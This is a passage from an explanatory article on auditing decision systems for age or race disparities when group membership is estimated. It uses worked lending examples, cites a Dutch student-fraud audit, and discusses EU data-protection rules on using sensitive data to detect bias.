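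Suppose the lender had no ages and the auditor estimated who was 60 or over. Of the 2,000 applicants labelled older, 1,600 really are, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.8. Of the 8,000 labelled younger, 7,200 really are, so the negative predictive value (NPV) is 0.9. Let d₁ and d₀ be the true approval rates of older and younger people. Assume that errors in estimated age are unrelated to the decision, given true age. Mislabelled people then have the same approval rate as everyone else in their true group, and the rates the auditor sees are

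labelled older: PPV·d₁ + (1 − PPV)·d₀

labelled younger: (1 − NPV)·d₁ + NPV·d₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = (PPV + NPV − 1)(d₁ − d₀)

The factor is 0.7, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7. An auditor who knows both predictive values can divide by 0.7 to recover the true gap. But those values depend on the population. If the method had the same detection rates at a lender where only 10% of applicants were older, its positive predictive value (PPV) would fall to 0.58 and the measured gap to 5.5 points.

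The assumption is likely to fail if the age estimate comes from the embedding that drives the decision. A 65-year-old who spends like a typical 40-year-old will probably get both the label "younger" and a younger person's chance of approval. In the extreme case, the head responds only to what the age estimate captures, and true age makes no further difference among people with the same label. The method labels two thirds of older people and 5.3% of younger people as older, so in that case

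true gap = (0.667 − 0.053) × measured gap

and 10 points look like 16.

| | True ages | Errors unrelated to the decision | Decision depends only on the age label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, older | 60.0% | 62.0% | 54.6% |
| Approved, younger | 70.0% | 69.0% | 70.9% |
| Gap (points) | 10.0 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The predictive values are the same in both cases. An auditor who assumed the errors were unrelated and divided 16.3 by 0.7 would report a gap of 23 points.

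In a more extreme example from Chen and colleagues, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, where 70% of people belong to one race, and no one in a poor neighbourhood, where 70% belong to another. The true gap in approval rates between the races is 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone the majority race of their neighbourhood would measure a gap of 100 points, while the formula for unrelated errors would predict 16.

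One proposal is to replace labels with probabilities. Each person labelled older in the lending example would count as 0.8 of an older applicant and 0.2 of a younger one. This recovers exactly 60% and 70% when the decision depends only on the label. More generally, it works if the group makes no difference to the decision once the estimator's inputs are known, as when those inputs include everything the decision depends on. An embedding is therefore a bad source of age labels but may be a good source of probabilities, provided the probabilities are accurate for these applicants and the head has no other inputs. When labelling errors are unrelated to the decision, weighting is less accurate than using the labels and shrinks the 10-point gap to 4.3 points.

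The method used to infer group membership can change the measured disparity. On about 17 million US mortgage applications, labels based on neighbourhood overstated racial gaps and probabilities understated them. In *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026), turning probabilities into labels removed over half of one component of the disparity and about a tenth of another in a set of US census records. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters to typical car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. Based on self-reported race, Black voters' premiums averaged $2.66 more than White voters'. If errors in estimated race had only mixed the groups, the gap would have shrunk to $1.71. It instead grew to $3.42 because both the errors and the premiums varied by neighbourhood.

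An auditor unwilling to make either assumption can calculate a range for the true gap. If the lender's auditor knows only the predictive values and the approvals in the last column of the table, the gap could be anything from 51 points against older applicants to 15 in their favour. Outside data can narrow the range. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) develops this approach for firms whose own records are incomplete.

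### Looking for clusters instead of ages

Another option is to look for any group that fares badly and then find out who is in it. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a rule that the Dutch student finance agency used to select students for grant fraud checks. The rule scored students on their age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. The audit software starts with everyone in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the decisions vary most. It then tests the differences between clusters on people it set aside.

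Clustering 214,599 students produced three groups. In one, with 35,042 students, the rule rated 50% as high risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. Data from the national statistics office suggested that 41% of this cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others. The cluster also contained unusually many students aged 15 to 18 and 25 to 50, which a comparison of younger with older students could easily miss.

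The software built its clusters from the same three characteristics that the rule used, so large differences in risk ratings were almost certain. The link to migration background came from the outside statistics. Holstege and colleagues therefore treat clustering as a starting point for human experts, not as proof of discrimination. A lender could cluster its embeddings too, but it would still need some people's ages to learn whether a badly treated cluster consisted of older people.

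### What the law allows, and what inference costs

Auditors in the EU can collect data on age more easily than data on race. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data on matters such as ethnicity, health and religion but not, as Holstege and colleagues note, to data on age or sex. Age is still personal data, so an organisation needs a legal basis for using it and should collect no more than the audit requires.

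An audit that combines age with ethnicity or health falls under the stricter rules. In June, the Council approved amendments to the EU's AI Act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They include a new Article 4a on using specially protected data to detect and correct bias. For high-risk systems, the law firm DLA Piper explains, this use must be strictly necessary, and it is allowed only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The EU's data protection authorities had called for strict necessity and robust safeguards in January, according to the National Law Review. The campaign group EDRi still objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards on such data.

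US lenders may invite applicants to state their race for compliance checks, on the understanding that the answer won't affect the decision. An organisation that lacks age data could ask for it on similar terms. If 2,000 of the lender's applicants answered, the auditor could measure the 10-point gap to within about 5 points, though people who answer may differ from those who don't.

Asking a sample of people their age is usually better than estimating everyone's. Estimation would put ages on file for 10,000 people who never supplied them, and it would place 1,200 of those people in the wrong group. The estimator could also be used later for other purposes, such as aiming advertisements at the elderly. If a sample is asked instead, the people who build the heads don't need to see the answers.

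A trusted outside body can also hold the ages and return only totals. The Dutch statistics office did this for migration background, rounding counts to the nearest ten and withholding results for groups of fewer than ten people. The removal test can work similarly, because LEACE requires only the covariance of each coordinate with age, not individual ages. But the lender could use those 64 covariances to build a linear estimator of customers' ages. If the lender shouldn't have one, the outside body should run the removal test itself and return only the approval rates.
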